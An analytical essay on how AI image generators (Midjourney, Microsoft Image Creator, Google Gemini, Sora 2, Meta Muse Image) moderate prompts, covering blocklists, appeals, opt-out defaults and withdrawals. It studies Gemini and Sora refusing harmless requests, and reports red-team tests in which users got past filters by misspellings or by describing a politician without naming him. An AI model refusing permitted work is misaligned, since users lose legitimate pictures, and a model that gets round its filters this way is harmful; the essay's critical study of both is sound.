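Holz said the ban was a temporary measure against violent and sexual images while the company "improves things on the AI side". Moderators watched how people used particular words and adjusted the list from time to time. His explanation suggests that the generator was partly at fault, because it might produce a gory or pornographic image when someone asked for an anatomical drawing. A check on the finished image could have stopped such pictures of a placenta and allowed the acceptable ones, but blocking the word stopped them all.

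The word block that stopped a cell biologist's gift also let through some images on the same subject that plainly broke Midjourney's rules. A variant spelling of a blocked phrase about gynecological examinations got past it, and the results included nudity and gruesome injuries.

### When a blocked word stops being useful

Blocking a word often misses prompts that express the same meaning without it, and it also stops innocent uses of the word. A provider may still be right to block the word for a while, depending on who its users are.

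A blocklist rejects every prompt that contains a listed word, whether or not the prompt breaks the rules. Suppose a provider considers allowing a violating prompt nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Under Elkan's rule, it should block a word if more than 10% of the prompts containing it are violating. In a week when thousands of people are faking a politician's arrest, perhaps 40% of the prompts containing "arrested" are violating, so the block is justified. Two months later, when the craze is over, the share might be 2%, and the block does more harm than good because it mostly stops people such as crime novelists and history teachers.

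The block may speed up this change. Someone set on making the forbidden picture has a strong reason to try other wording, while a novelist who gets a warning about abuse may give up. The provider won't notice unless its staff keep reviewing the blocked prompts, and a company that blocks words because it is short of staff may not do that.

### Fake arrests and a new moderator

In March 2023, realistic pictures made with Midjourney version 5 spread widely, showing Donald Trump being arrested and Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Midjourney added "arrested" to its banned words, probably because of the Trump pictures, according to Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza*. It also ended free trials that week, citing "extraordinary demand and trial abuse", and many people connected this with the fakes.

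Holz denied the connection. He told Gizmodo that people were opening huge numbers of throwaway accounts to get free pictures, and that this, during a chip shortage, was bringing down the service for paying users. The "new safeties" that Midjourney briefly tried were attempts to limit each person to one trial. His account is believable because trial users only had version 4, so ending the trials did not stop people from making more pictures with version 5. The change is better understood as a business decision that happened to come in the same week.

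Holz was openly unsure about his content rules. He told users that a company could be as strict as Disney or as lax as the Wild West, and that "everything in the middle is kind of painful". The Decoder observed that Midjourney couldn't freely add to its list of blocked words without making its product much less useful, and that people could easily reword a prompt to avoid the word "arrest".

In May 2023, Midjourney introduced an "AI moderator" that evaluated words in context. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*, a fast check scanned the whole prompt. If the prompt was flagged, the user could appeal, and a more powerful AI system rechecked it. The second check was "quite expensive", so Midjourney limited users to 25 unsuccessful appeals a day. The company hoped for "an almost 100% chance of getting innocent prompts through".

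That would depend on users appealing. Suppose the fast check wrongly blocks 5% of harmless prompts, and the second check reverses 90% of the wrongful blocks that users appeal. If every user appeals, 0.5% of harmless prompts stay blocked. If only half appeal, 2.75% do. Appeals also don't help catch violations that the fast check lets through, because users who get the picture they wanted have no reason to appeal. The new system therefore mainly corrected over-refusal, and any improvement in catching violations had to come from the fast check.

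Midjourney said that the moderator would replace word blocking for version 5 and older models, but word bans continued. By July 2023, Boucher was getting "banned prompt" warnings for some pictures of American politicians that Midjourney had made a few months earlier. In November 2025, Victoria University of Wellington's *How AI-generated images are reinforcing gender stereotypes* described Midjourney as still filtering out words such as "breasts" and "lingerie". Research at the university found that sexualized pictures of women could still get through.

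### Three phrases at Microsoft

Microsoft's tool, called Image Creator and Designer at different times, was also part of its assistant Copilot and used OpenAI's technology. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering manager who had worked at Microsoft for six years, said in January 2024 that weaknesses in DALL·E 3 made it easy to create violent or sexual pictures. He also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to alert the public, according to Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

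The Decoder (2024) reports that Jones took his concerns to Microsoft's AI division and to the managers of the image tool. He repeatedly urged the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and he said the company refused. In February he met with US Senate staff. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote on March 6 to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which confirmed to the Associated Press that it had his letter but made no further comment.

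Windows Central reports that his prompt "pro-choice" returned pictures of demons about to eat an infant, and of Darth Vader with a lightsaber beside mutilated children. Other pictures showed underage drinking and drug use. CNBC, which had seen his letters, also reported pictures of teenagers with assault rifles and of sexualized women in violent scenes.

By March 8, Microsoft had blocked "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, in its image generator. Stuff (2024) tried the phrases and received a warning that they might have triggered Microsoft's responsible AI guidelines. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that the tool blocked even the misspelling "pro choce", apparently to stop people from getting around the filter. The tool also began refusing requests for pictures of children playing assassins with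 assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. But The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) notes that it still produced images of violent car crashes, another of the problems that Jones had raised.

Jones had pressed for changes inside Microsoft for at least two months, and these blocks appeared within two days of his public letters. Microsoft may already have been working on the filter, so the timing doesn't prove that publicity prompted the blocks. But the blocked phrases closely match the published examples, as they would if staff had worked from the news reports.

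Blocking "pro-choice" was a poor way to repair Microsoft's generator, which associated the phrase with slaughtered infants. The phrase is an ordinary political label, and a person who types it probably wants a banner or an illustration for an article. The block hid the horrible pictures but also prevented legitimate use by supporters and opponents of abortion alike. It didn't help Microsoft find other ordinary phrases that had the same effect.

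### Testing the filters before an election

Election pictures are a good test of blocklists because only some fakes require a famous name in the prompt. In February 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote 40 prompts about the coming US presidential election and tried them on four tools, 160 tests in all. Half asked for Biden or Trump in compromising situations, and the other half asked for apparent evidence of voter intimidation or election fraud. If the original prompt didn't produce a convincing picture, the researchers reworded it and tried again up to five times. A test counted as a failure if any attempt produced a realistic picture that at least two researchers thought could mislead people.

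The group published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Tool | Failures on 20 candidate prompts | Failures on 20 voting prompts | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 13 | 13 | 65% |
| Microsoft's Image Creator | 0 | 15 | 38% |
| Stability AI's DreamStudio | 6 | 8 | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0 | 11 | 28% |

Image Creator had a perfect result on the candidates and the worst one on voting. A filter can recognize Trump by his name in the request or his face in the finished picture. But a request for a photograph of ballots in a dumpster names no one and uses only harmless words. Whether the picture is disinformation depends on the caption somebody later adds.

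Each count in the table is out of only 20 prompts, so a single prompt moves the failure rate for that kind of picture by five percentage points and the overall rate by 2.5. The test measured whether a persistent person could get a misleading picture in several tries, not how often a first attempt succeeds. DreamStudio rarely refused anything and did fairly well only because many of its pictures contained obvious errors, so a better generator with the same filter would have scored worse. The group noted that the voting pictures didn't appear to violate the companies' policies, so the providers' own rules may have allowed many of the pictures counted as failures. The group also tried no harmless prompts, so the test didn't measure over-refusal.

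On March 13, about a week after the group published these results, Midjourney began blocking pictures of Biden and Trump. It had been considering such a ban since at least February. Holz told users it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit" and called the measure temporary. He said he didn't care much about political speech but didn't want to spend all his time policing it. He added that people determined to make deepfakes would find better tools for it.

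The Associated Press asked Midjourney for a picture of the two men shaking hands at the beach and got a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, then an abuse alert on the second try. Between mid-March and mid-April, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, generated 8,700 pictures with three tools, mostly of German candidates for the European Parliament. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that Midjourney refused any prompt containing "Trump", although many people share that name.

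Midjourney's word blocking also let some prompts through. In June 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (2024) reported a new test with prompts about Biden, Trump and four European leaders. Midjourney's filter failed in 40% of cases overall and in half of those about Biden and Trump. The researchers sometimes got past it with a trivial change to the text, and in other cases by describing a man's appearance instead of naming him.

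Midjourney's failure rate for the two candidates fell from 65% in February to 50% in June, but this is weak evidence of improvement. The February test used only 20 prompts, so its 13 failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%, and the group doesn't give the number of tests in June. Comparing the politicians within the June test is more informative. Midjourney failed in 50% of the cases about the Americans and 40% overall, so it must have failed in fewer than 40% of those about the Europeans, whom the announced block didn't cover. The generator may have drawn the two Americans more convincingly, but blocking their names hadn't made them harder to fake than the Europeans.

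ChatGPT, which also checked finished pictures for public figures, failed in only 3.3% of the June cases, so a much tighter filter was possible. It had failed in 28% of cases in February, but all of those failures came from voting scenes and the June prompts were about politicians, so the drop doesn't mean that ChatGPT had improved.

Users could get past Midjourney's block on Donald Trump's name without trying. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Midjourney Thinks Donald Trump is President* (2024) reports that in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president, the news site Engadget asked for a picture of the president of the United States and received four of Trump. The generator had learned to associate the office with Trump's face, and blocking his name couldn't remove that association.

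One-off tests like these can also miss a filter that changes between them. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, turned news headlines into image requests and sent them to OpenAI, Stability AI and a smaller company, StarryAI, for 18 weeks around the election. According to Princeton SPIA's summary, *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, one company did nothing, one blocked names, and one rewrote prompts to remove them. Two weeks before the vote, one of the companies went from not moderating pictures of politicians to blocking nearly all of them. It never announced the change, so a user refused in late October could easily have thought the prompt was at fault.

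### What Midjourney allows now

A June 2026 version of Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* forbids using anyone's likeness to harass, defame or otherwise harm, and bans "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", but it doesn't ban all pictures of real people. Users may not make images for political campaigns or to influence an election, even if the image isn't misleading and the candidate wants it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, still listed the bans on campaign images and adult content in September 2026.

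The guidelines don't mention any blocked names, so they don't show whether the blocks on Xi, Biden or Trump are still in force. They say that Midjourney automatically blocks some text and images, and that a prompt that gets through isn't necessarily allowed. Midjourney therefore leaves much of the enforcement to users, asking them to delete pictures that come out indecent by accident and to report other people's violations. It counts blood as gore, so if it refused the drama teacher's *Macbeth* poster, the filter would be correctly applying the rule.

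## Withdrawing a feature and rebuilding it: Google Gemini

In February 2024, Google responded to an embarrassment much more drastically than Midjourney or Microsoft did. It stopped its chatbot Gemini from making any pictures of people three weeks after introducing the feature, and took about six months to bring it back. Users had complained mainly about getting pictures of the wrong people, or no picture at all, rather than about violent, sexual or deceptive pictures.

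### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to Gemini, formerly called Bard, at the start of February, using the Imagen 2 model. Around February 20, a former Google employee posted images generated from prompts such as "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman", in which nearly all the women appeared to be people of color. Other users, many of them right-wing critics of Google, then asked for historical figures and posted pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms and of American founders who weren't white.

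On February 21, Google acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and said it was working to improve them immediately. It added that showing a wide range of people was generally good because people around the world use Gemini. Robertson, in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, describes what Gemini was producing that day. A request for a US senator from the 1800s returned what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although the first female senator, a white woman, served in 1922. A colleague's request for "a German soldier from 1943" produced a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. But Gemini depicted the Founding Fathers as almost exclusively white, and it refused to show Robertson any German soldiers or "an American president from the 1800s".

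Google may have been changing the system while reporters tested it. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini's wokeness sparks debate over AI censorship* reports that some users saw their results become more historically accurate in real time. So some of the refusals Robertson got may have been emergency blocks rather than part of the original problem.

Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, wrote that Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would tune the model further for historical ones. But on the morning of February 22, Google paused the generation of all images of people and promised an improved version soon (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Four days later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks",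 according to NBC Boston.

### Two separate faults

On February 23, Google published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which identified two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts that it classified as sensitive.

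Only the second fault is over-refusal. When a user asked for a 1943 German soldier and got a picture of an Asian woman, no filter had blocked the request. The filters also hadn't missed a prohibited image, because Google had no rule against drawing Asian women in uniform. A generator could therefore score perfectly on OpenAI's not_unsafe and not_overrefuse measures and still draw the wrong people every time.

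Fortune (2024) reported that Gemini refused requests for images of strictly white people. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), a New York Times column, described users who asked for a Norman Rockwell image and got a lecture on "harmful stereotypes", and others who could get groups of people of any specified race except white. Google said these responses were mistakes. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a prompt that Gemini should follow, and wrote that Google didn't want it to refuse to depict any particular group.

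Both faults probably came from attempts to avoid the failures of earlier generators. In 2023, a Washington Post investigation found that the prompt "a productive person" produced figures who were all white and almost all male, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of color. Other generators had made violent or sexual pictures and fakes of real people. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to avoid these failures. He didn't say exactly what made the model so cautious, but training it to avoid sensitive pictures could easily have taught it to refuse prompts that merely sounded sensitive.

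This is overcorrection, in which fixing one error produces the opposite error. The fix for the refusals is simple to describe, since Google needed a less cautious model. The pictures of soldiers needed a different fix, because halving the push toward diversity would have left some soldiers wrong and made the dog walkers less varied. Google needed to apply the push to some prompts and not to others. Carroll reports that Hassabis acknowledged this, calling the feature "well-intended" but saying Google had applied it "too bluntly" to historical figures.

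How hard the problem was to fix depends on what caused it. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* explains that Gemini rewrote users' prompts to add diversity, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3. The rewriting would be quick to change, but a full fix would take longer if Google had also trained the preference into the model. Raghavan's word "tuning" could refer to either the rewriting or the training.

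Some critics questioned whether accuracy was the right goal. In *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, Gilliard (2024) asked whether there was any right way for Google's AI to make fake images of Nazis. An accurate-looking fake could mislead people more than an absurd one, since nobody would mistake the absurd one for an archive photograph. That is a reason to label generated pictures clearly, and perhaps to refuse some, but it doesn't justify giving a history teacher a picture of a 19th-century Senate full of women, which, as Robertson points out, erases a real history of discrimination.

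### Tests that would have caught the faults

Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before Google fired her, argued in Time that developers should anticipate how people will use and misuse a system. Historical pictures were a foreseeable use. In her view, Google had foreseen the risk of showing too many white people but treated every request the same way.

A test along these lines needs several kinds of prompts, because the right result is different for each.

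| Kind of prompt | Example | Gemini passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Someone walking a dog | The pictures show a range of people |
| Specific | A white veterinarian with a dog | The person matches the description |
| Historical | A US senator from the 1800s | The person fits the time and place |
| Matched pair | A Black teacher, then a white teacher | It draws both |

Gemini would have scored very well on a test with only open-ended prompts, because a stronger push toward diversity could only raise its score. The historical prompts would have revealed the inaccurate pictures, and the matched pairs of prompts would have revealed the refusals.

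The test could have been small. If Gemini got one historical prompt in five wrong, a set of 20 would have had a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure. A random sample of everyday requests would have been much less useful. If only 10 of 1,000 were historical, about two would have gone wrong, and Google would have seen a success rate of 99.8%. The failure was common among historical prompts, but someone had to think of testing them.

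Google hasn't published its pre-launch tests, so it isn't clear whether they included historical prompts. The best evidence that they were inadequate comes from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure. He said the problem was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*).

Testers inside Google had found serious problems in the opposite direction before launch. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarizes a Wired investigation in which a former employee recalled tests of the generator without its safeguards. The prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. Employees asked for more time and urged the product team to block all pictures of people. Google launched the generator with people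 allowed, then blocked them three weeks later, as the employees had urged, after the public had found a different fault.

If the account is right, it shows a weakness in testing only an uncorrected model. Such a test can reveal bias but not the effects of correcting it. To find those effects, Google would have had to rerun the whole set of prompts on the finished product and after every update. Raghavan wrote that the excessive caution had developed "over time", so even a thorough test could have gone out of date before launch.

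Google had disclosed the previous July that it had a team for finding problems in its AI products (SiliconANGLE, 2024), but that wasn't enough either. An anonymous former employee told Fox Business (*Former Google employee*) that nothing forced the generative AI team to work with the team responsible for fairness. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, suspected that Google hadn't given the people doing this work the resources to do it properly in the time available. Both accounts fit Brin's, though Willner was guessing from outside the company.

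Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised changes in a memo on February 27. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) reproduces the memo in full. Pichai listed improved launch processes, "robust evals and red-teaming", and updated product guidelines. He also wrote that Google was already seeing substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts. Users couldn't check this for pictures of people, because the feature stayed off for another six months.

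### The return with Imagen 3

On August 28, 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return over the following days with a new model, Imagen 3. At first, only subscribers to Gemini's paid versions could make them, and only in English. Everyone else could use Imagen 3 for pictures without people.

Google's August rules barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google had already tuned Gemini against depicting real people in February, but its explanation of the failure hadn't mentioned minors. Under the new rules, the drama teacher could have paid for a poster of an invented adult Macbeth, but not for a realistic one of her lead actor. A primary school teacher could not have generated a picture of Victorian schoolchildren.

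Google credited technical improvements, better sets of test prompts, red teaming and clear product principles, but its announcement included no error rates for historical pictures and no refusal rates. The technical paper *Imagen 3* compares the new model with Imagen 2 and four outside generators and ranks it as the state of the art, but a general ranking can't show whether Google had fixed the historical errors or the excessive refusals. *OVERT* later measured over-refusals in Imagen 3 but not in Imagen 2, so it can't show whether Google had reduced them.

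### Looser rules and a second withdrawal

Google later let all Gemini users generate pictures of people. According to *Google Gemini can generate images of people again*, Gemini would start generating a picture of a celebrity, then stop and explain that it couldn't yet show identifiable people. If asked for a politician, it wouldn't start at all. This difference suggests that Google screened prompts for politicians' names but checked for other famous people after generation had started.

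Photo editing also brought back real people. In August 2025, Google gave all Gemini users a new model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, that could edit photographs while keeping faces consistent, which matters most when the picture shows someone the user knows. A year earlier, Google had refused to generate photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. OODA Loop's *Google Gemini’s AI image model gets a ‘bananas’ upgrade* describes the release as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI's image tools.

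On June 29, 2026, Google gave eligible users in the United States free access to a Gemini feature that makes pictures using their own Google Photos and other linked apps, as Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Gemini's smartest image feature is no longer locked behind a paywall*. Google had again started with paying subscribers. During the 2024 controversy, Platformer had suggested that chatbots might eventually solve part of the diversity problem by learning what each user wanted to see. Personal data can help Gemini guess which dog walker a user has in mind, but it won't help with a 19th-century senator, whose likely appearance doesn't depend on who is asking.

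Excessive caution about race seems to have continued after these changes. In the 2026 tests by Dai and colleagues, Google's Nano Banana 2 failed to produce a picture about twice as often for prompts about race as for the full set of prompts, although some of those failures may have been text replies rather than refusals.

Google withdrew another image feature in July 2026, one day after launching it. On July 30, it added Nano Banana 2 to Google Earth, where users could generate a photorealistic picture from a prompt, based on satellite, aerial and 3D imagery of any place in the world. Ammon News' *Alphabet rolls back AI image generation in Google Earth over policy violations* (2026) reports criticism that people could create fake scenes on top of real imagery of monuments and landmarks. On July 31, Google said users were sharing screenshots that appeared to violate its policies, and that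 it was removing the feature while it built stronger guardrails.

Schenck (2026), in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, notes that Google didn't specify the violations or what the new guardrails would block. Google pointed out that the pictures carried watermarks and never appeared to other people in the main Google Earth view. Neither measure does much for someone who sees a screenshot on social media and doesn't think to check it.

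### A full pause or a narrower repair

The 2024 pause blocked far more harmless pictures than bad ones. Reason reports that Gemini couldn't even make an image of a woman. The pause didn't help users whom Gemini had wrongly refused, since it extended the refusals to everyone.

Elkan's rule gives a rough idea of when such a broad block makes sense. Suppose 2% of all requests for people, and half of the historical ones, produced an embarrassing picture. Blocking every request for people would be worthwhile only if one such picture was at least 49 times as bad as refusing a harmless request. Blocking only the historical requests would be worthwhile as long as a bad picture was at least as bad as a refusal, so the narrower block is easier to justify. A user who gets an absurd picture of a senator can discard it. The damage to Google's reputation was much greater than the damage to that user, so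 a full pause may have made more sense for the company than for the people using Gemini.

The best argument for the pause is that Google didn't know how far the faults extended. A filter for historical prompts would have had to catch "a pope" and "a Viking", which call for historical knowledge but don't mention a date. Switching off the push toward diversity would probably have brought back the older bias of showing successful people as white men by default. And if Google had corrected only the examples in the news, as Microsoft appeared to do a few weeks later, users would soon have found others.

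These are good reasons for a pause of days or weeks, which is what Hassabis expected, but weaker reasons for one of six months. Google could have reopened the feature to a small group in the spring, with the tests Pichai had promised, and kept historical prompts blocked until the model could handle them. It may have preferred to wait for Imagen 3 instead of repairing a model it was about to replace, but Google didn't explain the delay in its August announcement.

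The Google Earth withdrawal is easier to defend. The feature was a day old, so few people can have depended on it yet. People also use Google Earth to see what a place really looks like. Filtering these pictures would be difficult too, because a flooded landmark could be a planner's illustration or a fake news photograph, depending on the caption. Google said that geospatial professionals had found the feature useful. It could have kept the feature for them while it worked on the guardrails, although a screenshot from a professional's account can mislead people just as easily.

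## Reversing a permissive default within days: Sora 2 and Muse Image

Google withdrew its Google Earth feature because of pictures that users had made with it. OpenAI in October 2025 and Meta in July 2026 retreated from defaults they had chosen before anyone used their tools. An opt-out default allows the use of a person's face or a cartoon character unless the owner objects, while an opt-in default requires the company or the user to get the owner's agreement first. OpenAI's video app Sora 2 launched with an opt-out for copyrighted characters, and Meta's Muse Image launched with one for photographs on public Instagram accounts. Each company announced its retreat three days after launch.

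### Defaults as a form of strictness

A default matters most when few people change it. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people would refuse to let strangers make pictures of them and 400 would agree, but only one in ten finds the form for changing the setting. Under an opt-out, 60 of the 600 block their pictures, and strangers can depict the other 540 against their wishes. Under an opt-in, 40 of the 400 sign up, and the other 360 can't be depicted even though they would have agreed.

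The 540 resemble misses and the 360 resemble over-refusals, but a provider's test scores wouldn't include either as errors, because the filter followed the provider's policy. Elkan's rule also applies here. Because 60% of the 900 people who stay silent object, an opt-in is the better choice if depicting someone against their wishes is at least two thirds as bad as refusing a picture that its subject wouldn't have minded.

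### What Sora 2 allowed at launch

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, as an invitation-only app that showed an endless feed of short AI-generated videos with sound. Users could record themselves to create a "cameo", a likeness they could let others use in videos. The app had different defaults for different subjects, and OpenAI changed some of them within three weeks.

| Subject | At launch | By October 20, 2025 |
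|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed until the owner objected | Well-known characters blocked |
| Living people | Consent required, but the filter missed some | Same rule, stronger filter |
| Historical figures | Allowed | Martin Luther King Jr. blocked, and families promised control |

OpenAI deliberately treated faces and characters differently. Music Business Worldwide quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as saying that the company's general approach was "to treat likeness and copyright distinctly".

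Opting out was hard work for character owners. OpenAI wouldn't accept a blanket request covering all of a studio's works, and owners had to report specific violations, according to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. A talent agency executive complained that the link OpenAI provided worked more like a tool for reporting infractions, and that OpenAI had no staff dedicated to copyright safeguards at launch, according to a Hollywood Reporter investigation cited in The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*.

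Users quickly filled the app with other people's characters. Cartoon Brew lists clips based on *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z* and *Rick and Morty*. SpongeBob SquarePants appeared in a Nazi uniform in one video and cooked illegal drugs in another.

OpenAI's head of media partnerships, Varun Shetty, presented the policy as giving users creative freedom. He also said that everyone else was doing the same and OpenAI had to keep up, according to *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* in the technology newsletter Newcomer. The newsletter published his remarks on Friday, October 3, and a few hours later OpenAI's chief executive announced a different policy.

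### From opt-out to something like opt-in

In *Sora update #1*, Altman wrote that copyright owners would soon get "more granular control over generation of characters". He described the new system as similar to the opt-in for people's likenesses, with extra controls. Owners could specify how users might depict their characters, "including not at all", and OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who took part. He didn't explicitly say what would happen to a character whose owner never replied.

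The announcement didn't satisfy Hollywood. On October 6, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, accused OpenAI of hosting a growing number of infringing videos (*MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2*, 2025). It insisted that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the copyright owners'. Warner Bros. Discovery argued that under copyright law, owners "do not need to 'opt out'" to prevent infringing uses (Lee and Masunaga, *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*). The talent agency WME told OpenAI that all its clients would opt out.

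Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA said it wasn't feasible for owners to find every use of their material, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). Even the studios, which could afford lawyers to watch the app, couldn't watch everything, and an independent animator with one successful character would have had less chance of keeping up.

Altman gave no date for the new limits, but they were at least partly in force eight days after launch. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* describes users struggling to make anything without getting an error. When its reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app refused because of possible "similarity to third-party content". It also refused Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, which are in the public domain.

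The change of default probably caused these refusals. An opt-out filter needs to recognize only the characters on a list of objections, while an opt-in filter has to recognize anything that somebody might own, including characters whose owners have never contacted the company. A filter built in a few days will tend to block whatever looks like a famous character. Pooh is a difficult case because Disney's later versions are still under copyright, but the Dracula of the 1897 novel has no owner who could have opted in. OpenAI could have reduced such over-refusals with a list of characters that anyone may use.

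OpenAI soon got complaints from both sides. On October 6, Altman told reporters that users who complained tended to call the app "way too restrictive" and object to "censorship". He promised to find ways to allow more over time (Field, 2025, *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*).

### Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston

OpenAI let users depict many dead people, even though the dead can't record a cameo or consent to one. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* mentions videos of John F. Kennedy, Princess Diana and Malcolm X. Some videos of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from police. Robin Williams' daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

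On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that OpenAI had paused videos of him at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. In their joint statement, they also defended the "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" (quoted in Graves, 2025, *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*). The arrangement worked like an opt-out for King's family, much like ChatGPT's opt-out for living public figures.

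Requiring opt-in for dead people would also cause problems. A history teacher couldn't make a video of Kennedy without his heirs' permission, and a family might refuse a portrayal because it was accurate. But under the default that OpenAI chose, grieving relatives had to see the videos before they could object. In California, heirs hold the rights to a dead person's likeness for 70 years. As a compromise, OpenAI could have required the family's consent for realistic videos during a similar period and allowed videos of people who died earlier by default.

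Sora users also made videos of a living actor, Bryan Cranston of *Breaking Bad*, without his consent. In one, an artificial Michael Jackson took a selfie with him. Cranston went to his union, and on October 20 SAG-AFTRA (2025) issued a joint statement with him, OpenAI and several talent agencies. They said OpenAI had required consent from the start and regretted the "unintentional generations". OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards for the voices and likenesses of people who don't opt in. The statement gives no figures for how often the filter had failed or how much it had improved.

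By this account, Cranston appeared in videos because the filter failed, so OpenAI needed to improve the filter, not change the rule. Some people in Hollywood didn't accept this explanation. Two unnamed sources told Lee and Masunaga that OpenAI had planned to include actors unless they opted out, which OpenAI disputes. Other agencies recalled getting contradictory messages. The best evidence for OpenAI is that the opt-in rule was reported before the launch, and so before Cranston complained. *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (Babu, 2025) summarizes a September 29 Wall Street Journal report that Sora wouldn't show recognizable public figures without their permission.

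The rule did him little good at first, though, because the filter missed him. He had to discover the videos and then ask the company to stop them, as someone under an opt-out does.

### What became of Sora

At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of realistic photographs of people. It later allowed videos made from such photographs, but moderated them more strictly than videos made with cameos, according to SecurityBrief Asia. It set even tighter limits on pictures that included children or young-looking people. Altman had promised this kind of gradual loosening.

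The opt-in for characters also attracted at least one large owner. In December 2025, Disney announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let more than 200 of its characters appear in Sora (Roytburg, 2025, *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood*). The deal supports Altman's claim that some owners were interested in what he called "interactive fan fiction", but it doesn't show that OpenAI needed to start with an opt-out. Legal experts told Lee and Masunaga that Hollywood's strong reaction might have been a way to push OpenAI into licensing agreements.

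OpenAI published a new overview of Sora's safeguards on March 23, 2026, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. It shut Sora down the same month because the app used too much computing power, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026). A notice now attached to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says the product has been unavailable since April 26, just under seven months after launch. According to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, the app and its model were among several costly side projects that OpenAI cut, and the company has since planned to bring Sora back. Neither Constantin nor The Information attributes the closure to the disputes over characters and faces.

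### Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

Meta launched Muse Image in its Meta AI chatbot on July 7, 2026. One feature let users make new pictures based on photographs from public Instagram accounts, and Meta had turned it on by default for all such accounts. If the drama teacher's lead actor had a public account, the teacher could have used his photographs for her *Macbeth* poster without asking him or uploading anything, and a classmate could have used them the same way to humiliate him.

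Instructions for opting out soon spread on social media, according to KIRO 7's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). The actor Hannah Einbinder urged Instagram users to turn the feature off. On July 9, SAG-AFTRA advised its members to do the same, called Meta's choice "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment", and demanded "a clear and conspicuous opt-in".

Meta withdrew the feature the next day. It said it had meant to provide a useful creative tool and give people control over whether others could use their public content this way, but that the feature had "missed the mark". The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) quotes this statement and the union's reply that withdrawing the feature was "the responsible thing to do".

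Meta's point about control is true only in the narrow sense that account holders could turn the feature off. On July 7, most of them can't have known that it existed. Someone who posts holiday photographs on a public account has accepted being looked at, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to let strangers put them in new scenes.

Meta withdrew only the Instagram feature. Muse Image still accepted photographs as input and let users edit the results by sketching on them, so someone who already had a picture of a classmate could still try to alter it, subject to the tool's other filters. The withdrawal removed an easy way to use millions of strangers' photographs, and Meta no longer appeared to be inviting people to do so.

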